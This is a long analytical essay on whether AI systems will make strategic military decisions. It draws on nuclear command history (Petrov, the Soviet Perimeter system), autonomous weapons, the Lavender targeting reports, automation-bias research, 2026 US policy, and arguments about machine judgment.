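The most obvious change is that nuclear weapons left leaders less time to decide. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and one fired from a nearby submarine can take much less. Christopher Ford, a former State Department official responsible for arms control, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026) that an American president warned of an attack might have only a few minutes to choose a response. He believes that the president would choose from a limited menu of attacks planned in advance, and that a request to spare some targets or add others would be very hard to meet in time. John Harvey makes a similar point in *U.S.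 Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (2019), where he calls the choice between major attack options the Cold War's "multiple choice test".

The planners who wrote the options therefore made much of the decision years before the crisis. Technology also limited the options. Akhromeev said that neither superpower could consider a selective nuclear strike until the 1970s, because earlier control systems couldn't support one. Before then, a leader who wanted a small-scale response would have had few options.

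Nuclear weapons also moved authority up and down the chain of command. In earlier wars a general could usually decide which of his weapons to use, but the US Department of Defense states that any use of American nuclear weapons requires the president's explicit authorisation.

But an enemy could kill the person at the top. Brodie had already noticed that one bomb on Washington could hit the whole executive branch, including the president's successors and the most senior military officers. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower secretly authorised certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time, or no means, to reach him. Under this advance delegation, the president decided who could act and under what conditions, but a commander would have to judge whether those conditions had been met. This recreates the principal–agent problem in an extreme form, because the principal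 might be dead when the agent acted. Payne mentions the danger that subordinates in control of nuclear weapons might not carry out their leaders' intentions, but he does not count it against his premise.

In one sense he doesn't have to, because everyone in these arrangements was human. But if radio's effect on naval captains matters to strategy, an arrangement that could move the decision to start a nuclear war from a president to an air force general matters much more.

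### Computers that gave the warning

Militaries used computers in nuclear decisions long before machine learning was good enough to matter. Johnson records that both superpowers automated parts of their command, targeting and early-warning systems during the Cold War to make sure they could retaliate after a first strike. Dimitri Scheftelowitsch, writing from an engineer's perspective in a volume from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, likens early-warning radar to other cases in which people delegate a decision to a computer. The radar system classifies a signal as an incoming missile and alerts the staff, but it does not decide whether to go to war.

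Computer warnings of a nuclear attack can be wrong. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training simulation had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellite and radar data directly, found no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes.

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that he had not expected a real attack to start with so few missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed them. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors.

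Petrov's reasoning closely fits Payne's account of strategy. He had to ask what an American president who wanted to destroy the Soviet Union would do, and launching only five missiles made no sense. But he had a decision to make only because the computer raised an alarm, which left him a few minutes to judge whether it was real. No one can know whether he alone prevented a nuclear war, as some accounts suggest, because he had no authority to launch missiles and his superiors might also have doubted the warning.

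Payne cites another scare from that autumn, when the NATO exercise Able Archer supposedly alarmed Moscow by accident. Akhromeev denied that the General Staff had thought war was imminent that year and accused the KGB defector Oleg Gordievsky of inventing the story to improve his standing in the West.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union went furthest in automating retaliation. If its leaders feared that they and their communications would not survive an American attack, they could try to fire first, or they could build something that would retaliate after they were dead. Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", was the second solution. An interview broadcast by KPBS (2009) and IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* describe it in much the same way, and Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, adds some technical details. Together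 with the usual account of how it was switched on, they give this sequence:

1. A senior official activates the system in a crisis.
2. Sensors look for the shaking, light and pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they find them, the system checks whether it still has a link to the General Staff. If it does, and there are no further signs of attack for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, it shuts down.
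4. If the link is dead, the system passes the authority to launch to whoever is on duty in a deep bunker.
5. If those officers decide to fire, command missiles take off and broadcast launch codes to the surviving intercontinental missiles, which can leave their silos even if their crews are dead.

Steps 2 to 4 are automatic, and the dispute is about whether step 5 needs a person. Ford thinks it apparently doesn't, and calls Perimeter a "killer nuclear robot". Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who spent his career on nuclear command systems, visited the bunkers in the early 1980s. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), a handful of duty officers in the bunkers would have made the decision.

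Surikov's interview suggests how both versions came to circulate. He said he and his subordinates had designed a fully automatic trigger, which would have launched the command missiles if the sensors detected an attack and the leaders were dead or out of contact. The head of his institute and the Communist Party's secretary for military industry approved it. Akhromeev then rejected it on the advice of another general, apparently after becoming chief of the General Staff in September 1984. Surikov said the automatic trigger "was never realized". This fits Beudot's account, in which Perimeter entered service in 1985 with three duty officers.

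Surikov designed the automatic version, so his testimony is better evidence than a later description from outside, and the system that entered service probably left the final choice to people. But the record of his testimony comes from an interviewer's notes, and the Soviet Union or Russia could have changed the system since. According to Johnson, the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was operational, but its capabilities are unknown.

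Perimeter was more than a warning system. A computer would have determined that the country's leadership was gone and passed the power to launch nuclear weapons to officers who might be very junior. They would have had no superior to ask and probably little information beyond what the system gave them. Payne can say that a human would still have made the last decision, but the computer would have chosen who made it.

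Akhromeev's refusal also shows that people stayed in charge of nuclear weapons because somebody chose to keep them there. The premise that *nuclear weapons* left human minds in charge is poorly worded, because it implies that this followed from how the weapons worked. Engineers had designed a way to leave people out, and two important officials had approved it, but Marshal Akhromeev refused. Governments can make the same choice about AI, and some have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons.

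### Rules that people wrote

Payne has a good reply to most of this. Even a fully automatic Dead Hand would have carried out a rule that Soviet engineers wrote and Soviet leaders approved, so people would have made the decision to retaliate years in advance. Like an anti-tank mine, which explodes under conditions that people have set, the system would have had no strategy of its own.

But much military AI fits the same description. Ford's example is a ship's defensive gun that can fire at incoming missiles by itself once the crew switches it to automatic. Scheftelowitsch argues that the line between automation and autonomy is fuzzy at best, and that people set an autonomous system's goal, explicitly or implicitly, in almost all applications. If a human-written rule makes Perimeter's output a human decision, then a human-written goal might make an AI system's output a human decision too. And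 if AI systems count as making decisions despite these goals, so would a fully automatic Dead Hand.

Still, a system given a goal makes some choices that a written rule would have fixed in advance. Anyone who read Perimeter's rules could have worked out what it would do if the sensors reported explosions and the line to Moscow was dead. But someone who knows only that a learned system's goal is to protect a fleet cannot work out which ship it will fire on first. Its designers may have to run it to find out, as AlphaGo's designers did.

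But the difference is one of degree. The engineers who wrote the Soviet warning software understood its rules, yet sunlight on clouds still triggered a false warning of attack. People can understand a rule fully without foreseeing every situation in which it will be applied. Automating the rule removes the chance for someone to notice that it was not written for the situation at hand, whether the system is a 1980s computer or a modern AI.

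If Payne's premise means that nuclear weapons left human decision-making unchanged, it is false. Nuclear weapons cut the time for some decisions to minutes, confined leaders to plans written in advance, moved authority between presidents, generals and duty officers, and made people depend on computers to know whether they were under attack. The claim that machines had no part in deciding is also too strong, since Perimeter's designers gave a computer the job of transferring command.

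Nuclear weapons did leave human decision-making unchanged in a narrower sense, because they did not bring into strategy anything that worked out for itself what to do. As far as anyone knows, people made every decision about whether to use them, and the automatic systems around them followed rules that people had written and could read. This distinguishes nuclear weapons from an AI system that chooses between military options in ways its makers did not specify and could not predict, but not from the large amount of military software that sorts signals, applies fixed criteria and passes the result to an officer with very little time to question it.

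## When a machine, rather than a person, makes the decision

Payne's argument needs AI systems to make strategic decisions. People who argue over whether they will do so often have different things in mind, because soldiers and journalists speak of a machine "deciding" in at least four situations:

- It carries out a preset rule. People specify the condition and the response in advance, and the machine detects when the condition holds.
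- It recommends. The machine proposes a target or a course of action, and a person accepts or refuses.
- It chooses within limits. People set a purpose and some boundaries, such as an area and a period of time, and the machine picks the target or the moment.
- It sets the goal. The machine determines what the force is trying to achieve.

In the sense that matters for Payne, a machine makes a decision when its output, rather than any person's own assessment, settles a choice among military options. Setting the goal would qualify, but as far as anyone knows, no armed force has let a computer do that. Choosing within limits also qualifies, though the choice may be small. Following a preset rule, as Perimeter does, doesn't qualify, because people made the choice when they wrote the rule. Recommendations are harder to classify because it depends on how the officer uses them. If she weighs a recommendation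 against what she knows, she makes the decision, but if she accepts it only because it came from the system, the machine does.

A machine's recommendation to launch a nuclear strike matters far more than its free choice of which of two incoming rockets to intercept, so the list isn't ordered by importance.

### From the sea mine to the drone that picks its target

A contact mine follows one of the simplest preset rules. It explodes when a ship touches it, whether the ship is a destroyer or a ferry. Sailors decide where to lay the mine, and nobody calls it a decision-maker, although it may kill people whom no one chose to kill.

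A torpedo is slightly harder to classify. In *The Machine Beneath*, three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), describe the US Navy's Mk 48. A person fires it at a chosen ship after entering search limits meant to keep it away from civilian vessels. If it detects a different ship inside those limits, it homes in on that ship and destroys it without human approval. The officers reasonably put the torpedo's "decision" in quotation marks, because it is following a rule that happens to produce a result its operator didn't want.

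Air-defence systems can work in the same way. A ship's defensive gun in automatic mode engages anything it detects as a target, friendly or not, so the crew decides when to switch it on. Even when a crew makes the final decision to fire, it can still depend on the machine. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The soldiers fired because the system had classified the jet as a missile. They had about a minute to act and little means of checking the classification.

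The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. It has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that the Harpy arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, a system that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". But the Harpy decides little, because people specified which signals it should look for.

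Russia's V2U drone is a better example of choosing within limits. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly use AI to recognise, select and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming has cut the radio link. If it identifies targets from what it learned in training rather than from a list of signals, the people who launch it can predict roughly, but not exactly, what it will attack. Ukrainian intelligence may be biased because the two countries are at war, and such claims are hard to check from outside. For example, a 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes.

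Inspecting a drone would not necessarily show whether a
 machine or a person makes the decision. According to Just Security, the American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission under supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. The same drone would fall into a different category if its owners changed their procedures.

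Just Security also describes a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks that might have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether the commander selected those targets, because the formation she chose no longer exists. The drones would be choosing within limits she never quite set, and it would be hard to say who was responsible if they hit the wrong vehicle.

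Choosing which tank to hit is far from a strategic decision, and Payne expected machines to take over such choices. Most of the systems that come closest to making strategic decisions do not fire weapons.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported on Lavender, an Israeli system that processed surveillance data on most of Gaza's population and scored each person on how likely they were to be a militant. Their account relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who said the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war. The army had checked a sample by hand, found the system about 90 per cent accurate, and approved its general use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male.

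The army denied much of this. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently.

Both sides describe software that informs or recommends, but they disagree about what the analysts did with its output. If the analysts examined each case, people made the decisions. If they spent 20 seconds confirming that the target was a man, the system's output settled the most important question, whether he was a militant. Checking the target's sex catches a few mistakes, such as when a suspect had passed his phone to his wife, but it does not catch a male civilian wrongly marked as a fighter. On the officers' account, Lavender decided who counted as a target, even though a person approved each strike.

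According to that account, people still made some large choices. They decided how high a score would make someone a target and how many civilian deaths to accept, and they judged a 10 per cent error rate tolerable. That last choice effectively replaced thousands of individual judgments with one judgment about the system. An army can do this deliberately and take responsibility for it, but it can't then cite the individual approvals as evidence that someone considered each case.

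### A leader with a list of options

Suppose a president's staff ask a language model to draft responses to a naval blockade. The model produces four, with estimated costs, and the president picks the second after arguing with her advisers for an hour. She didn't rubber-stamp the list, and she could have rejected any bad option on it, but the model determined which options she compared. It may have left out a fifth, such as a private offer through a neutral government, which she can't consider unless she or her advisers notice that it's missing.

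Human staffs also narrow a leader's options, and the menus of nuclear attacks that American planners write in advance are an extreme case. A leader who worries about this can ask a second group of advisers to draw up options from scratch. She can do the same when a language model has narrowed her options, as long as the second group doesn't consult the same model.

Companies already sell models for this kind of work. Scale AI promoted its Defense Llama, a version of Meta's language model, to strategic planners for planning operations and understanding an adversary's vulnerabilities (Erskine and Miller, 2026, *Computer says, “war”?*). The company also talks of "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. Just Security finds it unclear where this falls under the Pentagon's definitions, which cover weapons rather than lists of options.

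### Whether approval keeps a decision human

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is good reason not to. If this bias is strong, requiring human approval does little to check the machine's decisions.

The evidence on machine decision-making is more mixed than many warnings suggest. Paul Lushenko ran the most recent experiment on officers, published in a 2025 article that Erskine and Miller introduce. He varied the features of imagined AI systems and measured how these affected the trust of senior American officers who might use the systems for strategic deliberations. The officers said what they would trust, which may differ from what they would do if given a wrong recommendation.

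In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants received advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. An officer who has taken a short training course may therefore be more vulnerable to this bias than one with no training, although the participants were members of the public and had no lives at stake.

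*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, two with 605 and 904 participants and a third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and they were no more likely to follow the algorithm's. The civil servants took part shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm that had helped officials wrongly accuse families of benefit fraud, which may have made them unusually wary. The experiments also don't show how much people defer to either source, because an official who accepted every prediction from both would show no automation bias by this measure.

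An older experiment found a much larger effect. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. Many also followed the aid when it recommended the wrong action, although they could have checked it against other instruments that they knew to be reliable.

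Together these studies suggest that deference varies widely with the person and the task, so an armed force would have to measure it in its own headquarters. It could insert known errors into the recommendations and count how many the officers catch. If Lavender was wrong about one person in ten and its users rejected one in a hundred, they caught at most a tenth of its errors.

Reasonable trust in a machine can also end badly. Price and colleagues cite the Man Group, an investment firm whose engineers couldn't explain why an AI system was making its trades. The firm isolated the system at first, then adopted it after it made consistent profits in test runs, and AI came to help manage more than $12 billion. An investor can learn from thousands of trades whether that trust is deserved, and survive the bad ones, but a government has very few wars from which to learn whether a system gives good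 advice about starting one.

### The decision to go to war

In 2018, Price and colleagues published a short piece of fiction about a nuclear war that begins in May 2024. In it, the United States and China each have an AI system, called EARS and AMAS respectively, that analyses intelligence and recommends actions. Neither system can authorise lethal force, but China has connected AMAS directly to logistics, cyber operations, satellites and power supplies so that preparations can start without delay.

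At 4.35 one morning a Vietnamese fishing boat collides with and sinks a Chinese vessel carrying secret weapons equipment. An American carrier group enters the area ten minutes later. At 4.47 the American system, EARS, reports that Chinese logistics systems are activating, satellites are manoeuvring and power is surging at gun sites. American leaders begin to confer, and at 5.05 the Chinese system, AMAS, reports the extra communications traffic between Washington and the Pacific. At 5.15 the Americans raise their alert level on EARS's recommendation, to deter an attack. AMAS classifies this as preparation for a strike and recommends striking first, and Chinese leaders agree at 5.20. Seven seconds later EARS warns that missiles will reach the Philippines in 73 seconds, and recommends a limited nuclear strike. By 6.24, millions of people are dead.

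In the story, leaders on both sides make every decision to use force. But some of the Chinese activity that alarms the Americans is automatic preparation by AMAS, the Chinese system, and some of the American activity that AMAS flags as alarming is leaders discussing reports from EARS, the American system. Price and colleagues compare these leaders to drivers who follow a map application because it is normally right, without knowing how it chose the route. Petrov had his own reasons to doubt the computer's warning in 1983, but the leaders in the story have no time to find reasons for doubt.

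The story shows that a war can begin this way without anyone breaking a rule that a human must authorise lethal force. It isn't evidence of how likely such a war is, because in fiction each system can be made to misread the other at the worst moment. Since the rule may not be enough, Price and colleagues suggested that states might ban such systems from even recommending a strategic attack, or build automatic delays into each step of escalation. A state that expected its rival to cheat would find the delays hard to accept.

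Erskine and Miller describe two ways existing AI could enter a decision to go to war, one of which is automated self-defence. A system might respond to a cyber attack, or to another side's underwater drone, in a way that amounts to starting a conflict. They cite the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, who imagines underwater vehicles escalating a clash partly because one of them can't interpret a warning shot. No one would have given that vehicle the goal of starting a war. It would make a tactical choice, which would have strategic consequences because of where the vehicle was and what it hit. This is the most plausible way for a machine to make a strategic decision in the full sense of Payne's premise.

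The other way is decision support, where systems supply predictions and recommendations and people make the final decision. Erskine and Miller mention reports that firms have already tested software to predict adversaries' aggression, including a tool built with American special forces to predict Taliban attacks. They worry that leaders may mistake fluent output for reasoned judgment, and could be reduced to endorsing conclusions they can neither understand nor audit. They call more direct use of AI in such decisions "imminent and inevitable", a strong claim given that they also describe it as speculative. They infer it mainly from the spread of AI in other fields and from pressure to keep up with rivals. Those are good reasons to expect AI in intelligence reports, but weaker reasons to expect leaders to rely on it when deciding whether to go to war.

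AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that political leaders won't let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They usually trust their own judgment, and would not let a machine choose even a Supreme Court nominee. Authoritarian rulers are still less inclined to share power, and in China one man holds the authority to launch. Armed forces also have little use for AI in this role. They need it to find moving targets in a long conventional war, whereas nuclear plans mostly concern large targets chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions, although a government would be unlikely to publicize its most secret projects.

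This argument is convincing about the authority to launch, which Erskine and Miller agree almost nobody wants to automate, but less convincing about advice. AI Frontiers considers it very unlikely that a leader would consult an AI, or follow one against his own judgment. In the PRISM story, however, the leaders follow their own judgment, which they form from facts the machines supply. A president who never consults a language model may still read a briefing that analysts wrote with one. AI Frontiers accepts something close to this when it warns that AI could mislead overconfident leaders and that AI-guided weapons could leave them only minutes to respond.

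### Laws and promises in 2026

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires that weapons allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop (a person who must start any action), though many people believe the rules do require one. The directive sent proposals for autonomous weapons to a demanding review by senior officials, with some exemptions. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that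 the new version kept the old definition of an autonomous weapon, objected that it does not apply to the CIA, and urged the department to limit the use of waivers.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War (the defence secretary) 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version seems to have been made public by October. The memorandum holds commanders and heads of agencies accountable for keeping AI use lawful. It also replaced a Biden-era memorandum, a change that Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes as a shift from caution to speed. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the memorandum orders agencies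 to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Limits on that use therefore depend more on the government's own rules.

Military doctrine has moved in the same direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes targeting guidance that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 and Bloomberg reporters later saw. The guidance calls current practice "human in the loop" and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Strategists call the latter a human *on* the loop, because the person can stop an action but doesn't start it. The guidance adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The reply and the guidance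 can both be true, since the reply describes current practice and the guidance describes autonomous systems as a future possibility.

Congress has also begun to act, though mostly in drafts. A Senate committee has approved rules on the subject, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but committee approval does not make them law. The Senate's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would also create a separate command for robotic and autonomous systems. The Pentagon already plans something similar for October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

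Promises about nuclear weapons are firmer. The United States said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and has repeated since, that it will keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use them. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 also calls for a human in the loop. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers lists this among the agreements "prohibiting" autonomous nuclear decisions, but the agreement was a political statement, not a treaty, and gave neither side a way to check on the other.

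The word "informing" makes the American promise broader than the one Biden and Xi made, because it also covers the warnings and assessments behind a launch order. But the promise requires only that a person take part, so an analyst who glances at an AI system's assessment and forwards it would satisfy the wording.

Outside the nuclear field, governments have promised very little about AI that informs a decision to go to war. Erskine and Miller call this a blind spot. International talks have concentrated on weapons because the harm from weapons is easier to see and because governments don't like to discuss limits on their own deliberations. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 61 states supported a declaration that did mention miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict, but it isn't binding.

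Rules also need people to apply them. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that three of the ten officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage, but continuous monitoring is how an armed force would find out that its officers were approving everything a system recommended.

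### Decisions that no one person makes

Zweibelson (2023), in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, writes that until very recently only humans made decisions in warfare. That is true, but several people usually share a decision. In a large headquarters, one officer proposes a target, another estimates the damage, a lawyer reviews it, and a general signs a list of forty targets, so each can truthfully say that the decision was not really his.

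The same thing happens to national leaders. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II, hoping that Britain and France might stay out of the war, told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole German army east against Russia. Moltke replied that this was impossible, because staff officers had spent years planning the deployment in the west and nobody could improvise another. The Kaiser had the authority to decide, but his options came from an organisation whose plans he could not check. If a system makes the decision even when a person approves it, then armies were making decisions without a human decision-maker long before computers.

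A machine adds something to this, though less than Zweibelson suggests. Members of a bureaucracy can object, as Marshal Akhromeev did when he refused a fully automatic Perimeter. They can also disagree afterwards about what was possible. The general who ran the German railway department in 1914 later published a book to show that the army could have turned east after all. Price and colleagues argue that investigators could in principle always ask the person responsible for a decision how he reached it, whereas the designers of an AI system may be unable to explain how it reached its decision. Erskine and Miller note that the minutes and memoranda left by government departments can also help to hold leaders to account for an unjust war.

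But people forget, lie and die, and the minutes of a meeting may have been written to protect someone. If engineers have kept a system's inputs, they can change one, run the system again and see whether its recommendation changes. Historians cannot do this with Moltke's decisions. Such tests would help an inquiry after a war far more than they would help a leader with fifteen minutes to decide.

The larger difference is that one system can do the work of many people at once. Erskine and Miller expect the 18 organisations of the American intelligence community to adopt separate systems, so a president might face several conflicting assessments. That would be confusing, but she would at least know that the matter was in doubt. If the agencies bought the same model instead, the same error could appear in the intelligence assessment, the list of options and the legal review, and each would seem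 to confirm the others. Everyone who signed the document might have read it carefully and still had no independent reason to doubt it.

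## Whether machines can exercise a commander's judgment

A machine may be able to make decisions but make them badly. If AI systems always made bad decisions about the aims or risks of a war, governments would have good reason to confine them to tactical work, and Payne's premise that they will make strategic decisions would probably be false. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argued that machines can predict but cannot decide what matters. Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, argued that machines use the wrong kind of logic for command at any level, including the tactical command that Payne expected them to take over.

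### Cheap prediction and scarce judgment

Avi Goldfarb is an economist and Jon Lindsay a political scientist. Their argument has five steps:

1. A decision has four parts: data, prediction, judgment and action.
2. AI makes prediction cheaper.
3. When something becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheap bread raises the demand for butter.
4. To use predictions, people need good data and clear judgment.
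5. Both are scarce in war.

Conclusion: the more an armed force relies on AI, the more important its people become.

Prediction here means filling in missing information about the future (tomorrow's weather) or the present (whether the shape under a camouflage net is a tank). Judgment means deciding what is valuable and how much of one thing to give up for another. *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, in The National Interest, gives the example of an AI that predicts rain, where someone still has to decide whether staying dry is worth the bother of carrying an umbrella.

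Suppose a commander has to decide whether to bomb a bridge. Enemy tanks are approaching it, and refugees may be using it.

- **Data:** she has drone video from 40 minutes ago, some intercepted radio traffic and a phone call from a farmer.
- **Prediction:** a system estimates an 80 per cent chance that the tanks will cross within two hours, and a 30 per cent chance that refugees will be on the bridge when the bomb lands.
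- **Judgment:** she decides how bad it would be to kill the refugees, compared with letting the tanks cross.
- **Action:** the aircraft attacks, or it turns back.

If stopping the tanks has value V and hitting the refugees does harm C, then on this simple reckoning attacking is worthwhile when 0.8 × V is greater than 0.3 × C, or when C is less than about 2.7 times V. Given the same forecast, a commander who thinks killing the refugees would be twice as bad as letting the tanks cross will attack, and one who thinks it would be three times as bad won't. If a better sensor cuts the chance of refugees from 30 to 5 per cent, the limit rises to 16 times V and both will attack. But a sensor can't measure the ratio of C to V. The laws of war don't specify it either, since they forbid "excessive" civilian harm and leave commanders to judge what is excessive.

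Commanders can make some of these judgments in advance. This commander could tell the system to bomb any bridge that tanks are approaching if the chance of refugees is below 5 per cent. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, an earlier version of their argument, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) accepted that such rules make automation possible, because one human judgment can then cover many cases. But this would be a bad rule on the morning a ceasefire was due to start. An enemy who guessed the threshold could also send his tanks across among the refugees. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect clever adversaries to respond in this way, by changing the problem if AI gets good at solving it.

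They sort military tasks by how much good data there is and how hard the judgment is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgment easy to define in advance** | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

The argument is weakest where it concludes that people must supply the judgment. Economics can explain why judgment becomes more valuable when prediction gets easier, but it doesn't follow that the judgment must be human. Lindsay himself has left this open. In an account from Georgia Tech, he noted that armed forces had automated many of their actions, then data collection, and were now automating prediction. He asked when they would automate judgment, or whether parts of it could not be automated.

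The definition of prediction also covers some of what Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgment. The decision this commander would make about the bridge after a day's thought is missing information too, and a system with records of hundreds of her decisions might predict it well. This is less far-fetched than it was in 2020, because her staff could now describe the bridge and her priorities to a language model in ordinary words and ask what she would want.

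Armed forces might also let people's judgment decline even as it becomes more valuable. Defense One (2026) found scant evidence that the Pentagon was trying to keep users of its AI tools mentally sharp, or even monitoring how the tools affected them. A former senior official said that the pressure to find more targets keeps growing in any conflict.

### Three kinds of inference

Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen, who study international relations, base their argument on the differences between deduction, induction and abduction. Suppose analysts are watching an enemy's field hospitals.

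Deduction applies a rule to a case. If an army always moves its hospitals forward before it attacks, and this army is about to attack, then its hospitals will move forward. Induction infers the rule from past cases. If the hospitals moved forward before each of the last nine attacks, they will probably do so before the tenth. Abduction infers the best explanation for a fact. If the hospitals moved forward last night, a coming attack would explain it, but so would an exercise, an outbreak of disease or a bluff, and the analysts may have to choose among these with very little evidence.

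Their argument can be set out like this:

1. Command requires abduction, because commanders have to act on thin evidence about situations that may have no precedent.
2. Machine learning relies on induction, which generalises from past cases.
3. Induction cannot do the work of abduction.
4. More data and computing power only provide more induction.

Conclusion: machine learning will never be of more than limited use in command.

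The first premise is convincing. No one can look up what an enemy general intends to do tomorrow, and he may do something no general has done before.

Hunter and Bowen also cite a good example of how generalising from past cases can fail. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, beat a leading Go program in 14 out of 15 games. He slowly surrounded a large group of its stones while distracting it with moves elsewhere, and the program didn't respond to a danger that a human player would have noticed. It had learned from a huge number of games, but few opponents had tried anything like this. The example shows that one program was brittle, but it hardly shows that machines can't find a surprising way to win, because Pelrine had learned the trick from another computer program that had searched the first one for weaknesses.

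*We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* also makes a mathematical argument, calling undecidability the biggest hurdle in a footnote. A problem is undecidable if no program can solve every case of it, and the article cites a proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering is complex enough to contain such problems. But people can't solve every case either, and some of them play Magic very well. A general likewise needs only to do better than the opposing general, even if he can't solve every problem in war.

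The premise that a system that learns by induction can't perform abduction rests on a confusion between how a system learns and what it can do afterwards. Children also learn largely from past cases, and they grow up able to explain things they have never seen before. A language model learns to predict text, which is a kind of induction, but the text includes medical case notes, detective stories and histories of intelligence failures. To continue text like that, a model has to produce explanations. The journal received the article on 3 November 2022, four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most of the systems the article discusses play games or classify data.

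### Language models and unfamiliar problems

If analysts ask a current language model why the hospitals have moved, it can list several explanations, suggest what evidence would distinguish them, and revise the list when that evidence comes in. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) say in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that such answers only look like abduction. On their account, models reproduce patterns from records of human reasoning without understanding the explanations or checking whether they are true.

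They may be right, but a commander can use a good hypothesis even if its source doesn't understand it. She should worry instead that the imitation might fail in situations unlike anything in the training text, which arise often in strategy. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

The results on abduction itself are not very impressive. In an early test, a model read two observations from an everyday story and chose which of two hypotheses better explained what had happened between them. *Abductive Computational Systems* (2025) reports that the model was right 68.9 per cent of the time, compared with 91.4 per cent for people. Models have improved a great deal since then, but *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey that also ran a range of models on standard tests, concluded that their abductive reasoning "remains at an early stage". The survey separates generating hypotheses from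 selecting the best one. Most commanders would probably find generation more valuable, because a staff can't conclude that the enemy is bluffing if nobody has thought of that possibility.

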